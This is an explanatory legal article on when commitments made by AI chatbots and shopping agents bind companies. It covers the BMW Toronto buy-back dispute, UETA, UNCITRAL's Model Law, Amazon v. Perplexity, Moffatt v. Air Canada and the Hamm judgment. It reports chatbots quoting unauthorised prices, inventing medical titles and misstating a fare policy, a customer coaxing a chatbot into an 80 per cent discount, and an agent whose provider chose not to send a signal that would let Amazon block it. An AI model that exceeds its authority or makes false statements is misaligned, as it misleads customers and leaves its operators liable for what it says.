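# Limits on Binding Commitments Made by AI Systems in Commercial Dealings

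## How a company becomes bound, and where AI systems come in

In commercial dealings, a commitment is a statement or act that the other side can hold a company to, such as an offer to sell at a stated price, an acceptance of another party's offer, or a change to an existing contract. Companies have always made commitments through people, and for decades they have made routine ones through ordering software that follows fixed rules. Many now also use AI systems (software built on a trained model that produces text or takes actions) to quote prices, grant discounts, negotiate and place orders. Contract law determines which of the resulting messages count as commitments. Agency law, the rules on when one person can bind another, supplies most of the ideas for deciding how far a company is responsible for a go-between that exceeded its instructions. A company can set its own limits in its terms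 of business and in its software, but the customer or supplier it is dealing with (the counterparty) usually cannot see them.

### The BMW Toronto dispute

A 2026 dispute over a used car raised most of the legal questions. Zack Giacomelli had bought a 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership BMW Toronto in 2023. The car developed expensive faults, and while it was in the dealer's workshop, Giacomelli asked online whether the dealer would buy it back. He received a text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto" with a price of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car loan. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* puts his counter-offer at C$28,500, while The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* puts it at C$28,000. Both articles draw on a CBC News report, and in both, Quinn called the higher figure reasonable and proposed to "lock in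 today at 3:30". According to Jalopnik, Quinn also said that "the team" would consider it, which matters legally.

Moments later, a sales consultant phoned to call the deal off, explaining that Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was an error, and the dealer would instead pay about C$20,000. The texts had not told Giacomelli that Quinn was software, according to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*. After CBC News contacted the dealer, it reinstated the original offer, and Giacomelli accepted immediately. The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, attributed the error to an employee's miscommunication. According to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, this led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the price the dealer was willing to pay. Shadbolt also told CBC that the dealer had set Quinn up only to relay buy-back offers that humans had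 made.

Because the dealer gave way, no court decided whether it had been bound all along.

### Offer, acceptance and the reasonable bystander

An offer is a proposal that becomes a contract as soon as the other side accepts it. Under Article 14 of the United Nations convention on international sales of goods (CISG-online, *Art. 14 CISG*), a proposal to a specific person is an offer if it shows an intention to be bound and is definite enough. It is definite enough if it identifies the goods and fixes the quantity and price, or a way of working them out. A proposal to the public at large is normally just an invitation to make offers, which English-speaking lawyers call an invitation to treat. Most advertisements are invitations to treat, so a reader who responds is making an offer that the seller may refuse. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that publishes model rules for international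 commercial contracts, adds that the more detailed a proposal is, the more likely it is to count as an offer.

Neither text governed Giacomelli's dispute, which fell under the law of Ontario, but the common law makes much the same distinction. A price on a web page is addressed to everybody, while a chatbot's reply goes to one person, often about one item and with an exact figure. A company that quotes prices through a chatbot instead of a web page therefore brings them closer to being offers, whether or not it means to.

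The common law judges intention by what the parties indicated to the outside world, so what anyone at the company privately meant is largely irrelevant. The Supreme Court of Canada restated this rule in *Ethiopian Orthodox Church of Canada v. Aga* (2021), a case about church membership. A commentary on Mondaq phrases the test as how a party's conduct appears to a reasonable person in the other party's position. Very little conduct can be enough. In Saskatchewan, a farmer answered a texted offer for a crop of flax with a thumbs-up emoji. The trial court treated this as acceptance and awarded the buyer C$82,000, and the appeal court agreed by two votes to one, according to *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada* on Eric Goldman's blog. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in July 2025, as Lawson Lundell's *Next-Generation Contract Formation* notes. McCarthy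 Tétrault's *Is an Emoji a Signature?* (2024) identifies the parties' history of making contracts informally by text as the most important factor. Such a history also matters for AI systems, because a company that has repeatedly honoured informal deals made by its chatbot will struggle to argue that the next one isn't binding.

On this test, Quinn's first text looks like an offer because it gave a definite sum for an identified car and was sent to the car's owner. Whether a company can escape because of a mistake behind the figure is a separate question. Giacomelli's case is harder to make on acceptance. *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, from UCDA, the association of Ontario's used-car dealers, argues that no contract existed, because a counter-offer rejects the original offer and the dealer withdrew before any acceptance. It also points out that Ontario requires a signed written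 contract and that the chatbot, unlike a human salesperson, was not registered with OMVIC, the province's regulator of vehicle sales. The association speaks for dealers, but its main point is standard law. UNCITRAL's digest of cases on the UN convention also treats a modified acceptance as a rejection and a new offer.

That rule also weakens an argument in *Contracts & Artificial Intelligence*, published by TC Walker Lawyers, the firm of a lawyer who commented in CBC's report. It describes a written offer stated to be valid until 29 May 2026 and suggests that the customer could claim to have relied on that period. Unlike the other accounts, it says a human consultant sent the offer. Common-law systems generally let the person who made an offer revoke it before acceptance. Even when an offer is firm, a counter-offer ends it under UNIDROIT's commentary, so a buyer with a two-week firm offer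 who replies asking for different conditions can no longer accept the original, even within the two weeks.

Giacomelli had two possible replies. First, merely asking whether the price could move is an inquiry and leaves the offer standing, so the exact wording of the counter-offer matters. Second, the proposal to lock in a deal that afternoon came after the counter-offer, so it could be read as acceptance of the higher figure. According to The Drive, the lawyer whom CBC consulted leaned towards this view because the chatbot had fixed a meeting. But the remark about the team counts against it, since an acceptance that depends on somebody's later approval is not an acceptance. The dealers' association probably has the stronger argument in strict contract law, but only because Giacomelli haggled. If he had answered "yes" to the first text, there would have been no counter-offer, and the dealer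 could have argued only mistake and missing paperwork.

### Actual and apparent authority

Even a clear offer binds a company only if the law treats it as the company's own. When a human makes the offer on the company's behalf, agency law decides this. In law, an agent is a person authorised to act for another, the principal, and to change the principal's legal position, so the industry's usual term "AI agent" is confusing in a legal discussion. Actual authority is the power the principal has in fact given the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides it into express authority, which the principal confers outright, and implied authority, which follows from the agent's position, from custom or from what the express task reasonably involves. Apparent authority, called ostensible authority in some countries, arises when the principal's own words or conduct represent to an outsider that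 the agent has authority and the outsider reasonably relies on that, even if the principal never granted it.

McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) notes that software cannot formally be an agent because it has no legal personality, though the law firm still considers agency law an intuitive fit. The distinction between actual and apparent authority can be applied by analogy. As Shadbolt described it, Quinn's actual authority was only to pass on prices that a human had set. Giacomelli saw a named representative, texting for the dealership, who quoted a price and set a time to close. The dealer had created that appearance, which gave no hint of the restriction.

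Apparent authority applies only when the other party's reliance is reasonable. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, describes a February 2026 Reddit post by the owner of a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to offer a discount and then raise it to 80 per cent, and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The code failed at checkout, but the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments box. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally stand behind their chatbots' promises, but accepts that this customer's conduct made the dispute easier to resolve. A buyer who has seen the discount rejected at checkout is in a much weaker position than a seller who received a price by text in answer to a simple question.

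The doctrine puts the risk on the principal for a practical reason. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the principal is responsible for managing apparent authority, and that outsiders would stop dealing with agents if a principal could change its mind and reject even an authorised contract. The company would then lose the benefit of having a representative.

### Four kinds of output

Calder Pumps, a company invented for this example, sells one model of industrial pump at a list price of $1,000. Each pump costs Calder $700, and management has set a price floor of $840. A sale earns $300 at list price and $140 at the floor. A sale at $750 would earn $50 but break the company's rule, and a sale at $600 would lose $100. Calder has connected an AI system to its website and its sales inbox.

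The least that such a system can do is state information, such as the pump's $1,000 list price or its flow rate. If the information is wrong, the company may have to compensate someone who relied on it, as Air Canada did after its chatbot misdescribed a fare policy. But the claim is for the loss that the error caused, and Calder has not promised to sell anyone a pump.

An indicative quotation goes further by giving a price for the buyer's particular order, say $900 each for twenty pumps, but it makes any deal depend on a later confirmation from Calder. Under a freight clause collected in Law Insider's *Quotations Not Binding*, the company's quotations are informational, and none is binding until the company agrees in writing to handle the shipment at a specific rate. The added risk is that if the system omits the words that make the price provisional, a reasonable buyer may take the quotation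 as an offer.

A true offer gives the buyer control over the final step. Suppose the system writes a price of $90 per pump instead of $900. A salesperson has a chance to catch the mistake in an indicative quotation before confirming, but if it is in an offer, the buyer can reply "accepted" and Calder must supply twenty pumps that cost it $14,000 for $1,800. Calder can revoke the offer if somebody notices in time. Under UNIDROIT's rules, the revocation must reach the buyer before the buyer sends an acceptance, so Calder may not know whether it is already too late. If the buyer also uses software, Calder may have only seconds to revoke.

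Finally, the system may conclude a contract or change one. The buyer sends a purchase order at $90 and the system accepts it, leaving no interval. UNIDROIT's commentary gives an older example, in which a carmaker and a parts supplier set up a link that generates and executes orders whenever stocks fall below a set level. The orders bind both companies even though no person handled them. That system followed a fixed rule that both sides had agreed. A language model negotiating in free text can change much more than the quantity. It might extend Calder's payment period from 30 days to 90, or accept a penalty for late delivery, and a check on the price floor would not detect either change.

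These steps are harder to separate in a chat than in theory, because the counterparty's reasonable reading of a message overrides the company's label for it. UNIDROIT treats the sender's name for a proposal as only a first indication of intent. In *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the editor of Canadian Auto Dealer concludes from Quinn that "authority must match risk": a system may answer routine questions or book appointments with little oversight, while a binding purchase offer needs defined controls and human approval. This is sound in principle, but the booked appointment was what made Quinn's exchange look like a finished deal, so even harmless tasks need monitoring when the same conversation includes a price.

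### Why companies hand over the power

AI systems appeal to companies because they can answer more requests faster. C.H. Robinson, an American broker that arranges transport for shippers, receives about 600,000 requests for price quotes a year in its North American surface division, roughly 1,600 a day. Staff used to answer 60 to 65 per cent of them, taking 17 to 20 minutes each, according to its finance chief in FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*; the rest got a late answer or none. An AI system now answers all of them in 32 seconds (31 seconds by June 2026, according to the chief executive in Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026)). C.H. Robinson (2026) also reports processing orders in 90 seconds, and in a May presentation C.H. Robinson (2026) advertised instant quotes "at all hours". These are the company's own figures. With a two-minute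 human check, each quote would take nearly five times as long, and the company would need staff at all hours to do the checks.

How far such a quote commits the sender depends on its terms, and freight companies usually attach conditions. Under FedEx's *Managed Transportation Terms & Conditions*, a quote is valid only until 11:59 pm Eastern Time on the day it is given, and only if there is capacity. C.H. Robinson revises its ocean freight rates if the customer's description of the cargo proves wrong, though its AI system's quotes are for truckload freight, a different service.

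The usual argument for automating purchasing is that buyers have no time for small deals. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe a progression from systems that only draft and advise, to systems that adjust prices or accept pre-approved clauses within set limits, to systems that negotiate from start to finish. Walmart uses a system of the last kind to agree replenishment terms with suppliers of frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, the software negotiates and a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart also uses software from the vendor Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Mistakes matter less with low-margin groceries, but automated deals can involve larger sums. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* reports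 that its software has completed more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations for the manufacturer Honeywell, including one that saved $65,000 with no buyer involved.

People make bad deals too, as the editor of Canadian Auto Dealer points out to readers who have overpaid for a car at auction. But an AI system that misreads a loan balance can repeat the error with every customer who writes in that morning, whereas an employee makes it once and may soon hear about it from a colleague.

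## Whose act is an AI system's output?

Asking whether Quinn's first text was an offer assumes that BMW Toronto sent it. Nobody would question that assumption about a letter signed by the sales manager. When software composes the message, a court needs an extra step called attribution, in which it treats the output as the act of a particular person or company.

When an AI system produces an output, such as an email replying to an order, attribution identifies whose act the email is. It is normally the act of the person who used the system for that purpose. Ordinary contract law then determines what the act amounts to, which may be an acceptance, a counter-offer or nothing at all.

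Suppose Calder Pumps rents its AI system from a software vendor, and the system accepts an overnight order for twenty pumps at $90 each. Attribution makes the acceptance Calder's, not the vendor's. Calder may still get out of the sale if the order and the acceptance specified different pumps, or if the buyer knew that $90 was a mistake for $900. It could make the same arguments if a clerk had typed the acceptance. But it cannot argue that the system acted on its own and that nobody at Calder therefore accepted the order.

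### The machine as an instrument

Long before language models existed, courts and legal writers had settled on treating software as a tool of the person who uses it. The Restatement of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of US case law, includes the example of a dog sent to fetch beer. The dog runs the errand but, like software, is not an agent in the legal sense. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the rule that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

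In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm's computer reinstated a motorist's lapsed policy so that it covered an accident that had already happened. The company blamed the computer. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held State Farm to the policy, reasoning that a computer only follows the information and directions people give it, and that people are at fault if it does not think as a person would.

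That reasoning fits a language model badly. State Farm could trace its error to employees, whereas a model can produce a sentence that nobody wrote or foresaw, and a different one when asked the same question again. If companies were responsible for their machines' errors only when a human had made the underlying mistake, they would be responsible for less as the machines became less predictable. A better reason to hold State Farm responsible is that it chose to issue policies that no employee had checked and kept the savings, and this reason applies equally to a company that uses a chatbot.

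Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a related case in October 2012. A customer booking flights on an airline's website typed "still unknown" into the name fields for a second passenger, although the site warned that names could not be changed after booking. The airline's system confirmed the booking and collected the fare. The court held that the entry's meaning depended on how a human recipient could understand it in good faith, not on how the system was likely to process it. Neither the confirmation nor the payment therefore created a contract to carry a second passenger. The same test could help Calder against a buyer who puts an odd condition in an order form, knowing that the software will accept anything entered there.

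The instrument theory takes an argument away from companies that set limits. If a salesperson sells a pump at $750, below Calder's $840 floor, Calder can at least argue that the salesperson had no authority to do so and that the buyer should have realised it. Calder can't argue this about a computer, which, like a dog, has no authority to exceed. On a strict view, if the system sells at $750, Calder itself has sold at $750 and has to rely on the law of mistake. Lawyers who apply the rules on apparent authority to AI systems are partly trying to recover the missing argument. Not every court accepts the instrument theory in full. A court in Hangzhou declined to treat a chatbot's promise of compensation as its operator's own declaration of intent.

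### The American rule and its gaps

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has enacted, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person's review. In the version enacted by the Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*, two parties' electronic agents may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person may also form a contract, including when the person freely takes an action that they have reason to know will cause the program to complete the deal. Clicking "buy" on a web shop is a typical example.

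The word "may" limits the effect of section 14. The section removes the objection that a contract needs two human minds to meet, but it doesn't turn any particular exchange into a contract. Its last subsection leaves the terms to the substantive law that applies to the contract, so a court still has to decide under general contract law whether Calder's $90 email was an offer and what the parties agreed about delivery. Section 10 covers errors separately.

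Section 14 also assumes that each program legally belongs to one of the parties. Another section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which nearly restates the question. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it doesn't explain when that is the case. This hardly mattered in 1999, because companies usually ran their own ordering software on their own machines. Today a seller may rent one firm's model through a second firm's chat product and use it on a third firm's marketplace.

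### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote its Model Law on Automated Contracting with such chains in mind. It adopted the text in July 2024 and published it with a Guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law covers any computer system that can act without the "necessary" review or intervention of a natural person. Because of the word "necessary", a company cannot take its system outside the law merely by having somebody supervise it. The definition also includes unpredictable systems, but the drafters avoided the word "autonomous" and wrote of a system's "actions" instead of its "decisions" to avoid implying that it has a will of its own.

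Under article 5, which resembles section 14, a court may not deny a contract validity solely because no natural person reviewed the actions that formed it. The same rule covers individual actions, including the modification or termination of an existing contract. A court may still deny validity on other grounds. For example, if Calder's framework agreement with a customer requires a manager to approve every price change, a change that the system makes alone can fail because of that clause, despite article 5.

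Article 7 supplies the rule of attribution that the American statutes lack. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure governs, even for messages that came before the contract. They may have agreed on it in a framework contract or by joining a platform with its own rules. Without such an agreement, article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

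Finding that person can take some work. Under the Guide, a court looks objectively for whoever has the strongest link to the action, and the relevant factors include:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usage and the parties' own established practices.

The person need not have known about the particular operation, and the court need not establish what he or she was actually thinking.

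The factors all point to Calder as the user of its rented system, because Calder put it on the website, set the price floor and keeps the profit. The vendor may run the servers, but article 7 attributes the output to the user, and any claim Calder has against the vendor over a faulty product is a separate matter. The answer is less clear if Calder lists its pumps on a marketplace whose own AI system haggles with buyers. The marketplace deployed that system and controls how it negotiates, while Calder chose the lowest acceptable price and receives most of the money. The Guide doesn't rank its factors, but a court would probably treat Calder as the user because the purpose of the contract is to sell Calder's pumps. The marketplace could avoid the argument by adding a sentence to its rules that says who the user is.

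Under the third paragraph of article 7, a court may not refuse to attribute an output to a company solely because the output was unexpected. A company that wants to escape an unexpected output must rely on the law of mistake or on article 8, an optional provision on unexpected actions. UNCITRAL also considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a system acted for it. One suggestion was to infer the party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put the system into operation. The drafters dropped the idea and left judges to find the relevant factors. This leaves a gap because contract law often depends on what a party knew or intended at the moment of agreement, when no one at the company may have been aware of the transaction.

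UNCITRAL's Model Law separates attribution from liability. Article 7 attributes an output to a person "to the exclusion of the system itself", but other law determines whether that person is liable. Had the Model Law applied in Ontario, it would have made Quinn's text BMW Toronto's act, whatever an employee had miscommunicated to the chatbot. It would not have affected the dealer's argument that Giacomelli's counter-offer ended the offer. Under Article 10, unless the law provides otherwise, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot avoid the consequences on the sole ground that it used an automated system. For example, if a statute requires sellers to show prices with tax included and Calder's chatbot leaves the tax out, Calder has broken the statute.

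A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, so a company has to check national law before it relies on article 7. It can also write the same rule into its own framework contracts, which the Guide mentions as a possible use. The UN General Assembly recommended the model law to all states in December 2024, and UNCITRAL designed it to supplement widely adopted older texts. By the time it was adopted, more than 90 states had enacted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, and a 2005 convention on electronic communications was in force in 18.

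### Terms that nobody could have read

Section 14 and article 5 both enforce contracts that no human has read. South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002 treats the two parties differently. It presumes that a party that used an automated system to make an agreement is bound by it, whether or not that party reviewed the terms. The other party is not bound unless a natural person representing it could have reviewed the terms before the agreement was made. Uganda's Electronic Transactions Act of 2011 gives the other party similar protection.

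The test is whether a person could have reviewed the terms, even if no one did. A web shop that displays its conditions before the final click passes easily. An AI system that negotiates in free text may not, for example if it adds a penalty for late payment in the same message that confirms the order. The rule is harder to apply when both sides use software, because each company is then both the user of one system and the party dealing with another. If the two systems settle a delivery contract in four seconds, the buyer can argue that no human had a realistic chance to read it. The seller can answer that the buyer chose to buy at that speed. Between two businesses, the seller's answer seems fairer, though the statute's wording gives the buyer's argument some support.

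These provisions don't directly contradict the Model Law. Article 5 bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because nobody reviewed the actions behind it, while the South African defence requires that the terms were impossible to review. A cautious company selling across borders would keep the terms in a fixed document that the other side can open before the system commits anyone.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

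All these rules attribute an AI system's output to the system's user. In 2026 an American appeals court had to decide who the user was when one company supplied the system and a member of the public gave it instructions. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional "Assistant" that can shop on the user's behalf. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site.

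Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity chose not to send a signal that would have shown when the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from the store. The court relied on an earlier case in which Facebook users' consent to another company accessing their accounts was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn permission.

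On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Judge Milan Smith's opinion found that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers itself, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court found that Perplexity had not entered them through the Assistant either. It described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*) and held that the customer was the person using it. Sending screenshots and instructions back and forth did not by itself amount to gaining entry. California's statute defines access more broadly, but the court reached the same result under it because it also concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

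In *Bockhorst*, the instrument theory bound a company to what its own computer had done. Here, the same theory helped a company whose servers directed the software at every step, because someone else had requested the shopping.

The court was cautious because violating the federal statute can be a crime, and judges therefore resolve real ambiguity in it against liability. It also feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The court limited its decision to "access" under the two statutes and to the facts before it, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

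Those facts are now in dispute. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August (FindLaw, 2026), and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then returned to the district court, where it alleges that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that, the first stage of the reasoning may not hold.

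Wu thinks the decision depends too much on where the software runs, even on the original facts. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer rather than the customer's machine, and the judges left open whether, on a different record, a provider's control over its system could count as entry. Wu would ask whose task the system was carrying out. A provider that only carried out the user's request would have the user's permission, but would lose it by using the session for its own purposes. This test would apply in the same way wherever the software ran. Wu partly concedes a practical weakness, which is that the website's operator never sees the user's instruction and may need a lawsuit to discover it.

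### Entering a website and making a contract

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns access, which the court understood to mean entering a computer system. In contract law, a shopping assistant's acts should probably count as its user's in most cases, but the decision doesn't establish that. Suppose the Assistant orders twenty kettles when its user asked for two. The ruling makes it likely that the user entered Amazon's site, but it doesn't establish whether the user accepted an offer for twenty kettles, could cancel the order, or could recover the money from Perplexity. The judges expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort.

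When a criminal statute is unclear, a court can give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, and the only consequence is that nobody has broken that law. In a contract dispute, giving one party the benefit of the doubt leaves the other with a loss. If the twenty kettles aren't the user's purchase, the seller bears the cost of shipping and returns. A judge therefore has to choose between two parties who may both be blameless, based on what each could reasonably conclude from the other's conduct. That issue never arose in the case against Perplexity.

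The person who accesses a site may not be the party to the contract. An office manager who uses Comet to order printer paper accesses the store, but the employer is the buyer because the manager acts as its agent. Under the Guide to the Model Law, Article 7 may attribute an action to a person who was using the system on someone else's behalf, and agency law then binds the principal to the contract.

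A website's terms of use are a contract as well, and the court noted that its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through them. Amazon's terms already allow it to close the accounts of customers who use AI systems on its site against its rules, although Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves those customers, since clearing Perplexity makes them the obvious people to sue. He also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company that had supplied ticket-buying software to brokers, and wonders whether Amazon could succeed against Perplexity on other legal theories.

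Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. If it works from Amazon's own servers, a court following the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might well find that Amazon is the one entering those sites. The purchase would still most naturally be the customer's, since the customer chose the goods.

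## What courts have decided about chatbot statements

Zack Giacomelli's dispute with BMW Toronto never reached a judge. Tribunals and courts in Canada, Germany and China have ruled on other chatbot statements, including a wrong answer about refunds, false medical titles and a promise of compensation. The Chinese case was the only one in which the judges had to decide whether a company must keep a promise its software produced.

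### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Canadian ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a refund of a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The airline sells reduced fares to bereaved relatives. Its chatbot wrote that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that had the opposite rule, that customers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way.

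Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt claimed C$880. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, so Air Canada was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for any static page. The airline's argument would have been weak even if an employee had given the information, since companies are routinely held responsible for what their employees tell customers.

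Air Canada also relied on its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, but it described the relevant terms without submitting them. Rivers held that a "sophisticated litigant" should know to produce a contract if it wants to rely on one. The case therefore leaves open whether a clear term would have protected the airline.

Moffatt had not named a legal ground. Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a tort, meaning a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. The claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this proved. There was little evidence on carelessness, because Air Canada had said nothing about how its chatbot worked. Air Canada had pointed to the correct rule on the other page,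 but Rivers answered that customers need not check one part of a website against another.

The award was C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Two slips in addition made the damages C$20 lower than the tribunal's own list of fares and taxes implies.)

The tribunal handles small claims, and other courts need not follow its decisions. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Within a week, the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it to fellow academics as a low-level decision, "only rather superficially analyzed". Lawyers still use it because they have nothing better. In October 2026, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) started from *Moffatt* in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* when they asked whether a South African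 company is liable for its chatbot's misleading statements.

### A false statement and a promise

Rivers awarded Moffatt damages for relying on wrong information and did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. A court that compensates someone for a false statement tries to put them where they would have been without it, while a court that enforces a promise gives them what the promise was worth.

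Suppose Calder's chatbot tells a buyer that new customers get a $300 rebate on a $1,000 pump, but no such rebate exists. Because of this, the buyer pays Calder $1,000 instead of buying the same pump from a rival for $950. If the chatbot only misdescribed Calder's policy, the buyer has lost $50. If it made an offer that the buyer accepted by ordering, Calder owes $300 and has no profit left on the pump. A buyer who would have paid Calder $1,000 anyway lost nothing from the false statement but could still claim the $300 as promised. Calder would owe that money even if it had tested the chatbot carefully, whereas negligent misrepresentation requires a lack of care.

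False statements are sometimes the more expensive kind of mistake. If the chatbot wrongly tells a buyer that the pump tolerates seawater, and the pump corrodes and floods a warehouse, the damage can far exceed anything Calder could lose on the price.

In Moffatt's case both approaches lead to about the same sum, so the award is easy to mistake for an enforced promise. Rivers subtracted the value of the flights from what Moffatt had paid, using the bereavement fare as their value because Air Canada had supplied no other figure. The result matched the refund the chatbot had described. Air Canada might have argued that a last-minute seat was worth its ordinary price, and on that valuation Moffatt would have had little or no loss.

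### The Hamm judgment

The German case concerned a chatbot's false statements about two doctors' qualifications, and nobody claimed to have lost money. Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen that sells cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 somebody asked it whether the two managing directors, doctors who appear in the media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were, and in later answers it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor has a specialist qualification, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany.

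The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Aesthetify a warning letter. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it reworked, adding an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The company admitted the error but refused to sign an undertaking not to repeat it. The association then sued for an injunction under the law against unfair competition, which prohibits misleading commercial practices.

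Aesthetify argued that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously, by statistical calculation, without any human decision. A contractor had trained it only on the company's own texts, which contained no such claim about the directors. The company added that people know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles.

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the company's whole defence (case I-4 UKl 3/25). According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the decisive test was whether the company was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it. The court took the company's correction of the prompt as proof that it had enough influence. Correcting a prompt can therefore count against a company, though one that left the error in place would hardly have done better.

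The Hamm judges compared the chatbot with a contract generator that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had considered in 2021. That software assembled a document from a customer's answers without anyone at the company looking at it, and the Federal Court still treated the result as the company's own act. The generator used passages people had written in advance, and the chatbot may not have, but the Hamm judges saw no legal difference because both companies had decided to let software answer their customers.

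The court also refused to treat the chatbot as a third party whom Aesthetify had merely failed to supervise. It said the company would have lost even on that view, because prospective patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications and a chatbot might well invent an answer. The court was also unpersuaded that the public distrusts chatbots. It found that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people, and it doubted that Aesthetify would have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots.

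The court prohibited the company from using the three titles in its dealings with consumers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered it to pay the association's €260 in warning costs. The injunction was still necessary after the company repaired the chatbot, because German courts presume that a violation may recur, and normally only an undertaking backed by a penalty removes that presumption.

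Higher regional courts usually hear appeals, but a statute sends this type of consumer action straight to them, so no lower court had examined the case. The judges gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions were new. The judgment was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In late November, *KI-Chatbots* (2026), an article for insurance brokers, still presented the Hamm ruling as the authority, so the Federal Court had probably not overturned it by then. Companies should still allow for a possible reversal.

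The judges expressly left open whether the result would change if a user had provoked the false answer with a slanted question. This matters for discounts, because a customer who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot towards 80 per cent off is also asking slanted questions.

A second German court soon ruled similarly on attribution. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a Munich regional court treated a search engine's AI-written overviews as the operator's own content and held the operator directly liable for the overviews' untrue statements about companies.

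### The Hangzhou judgment

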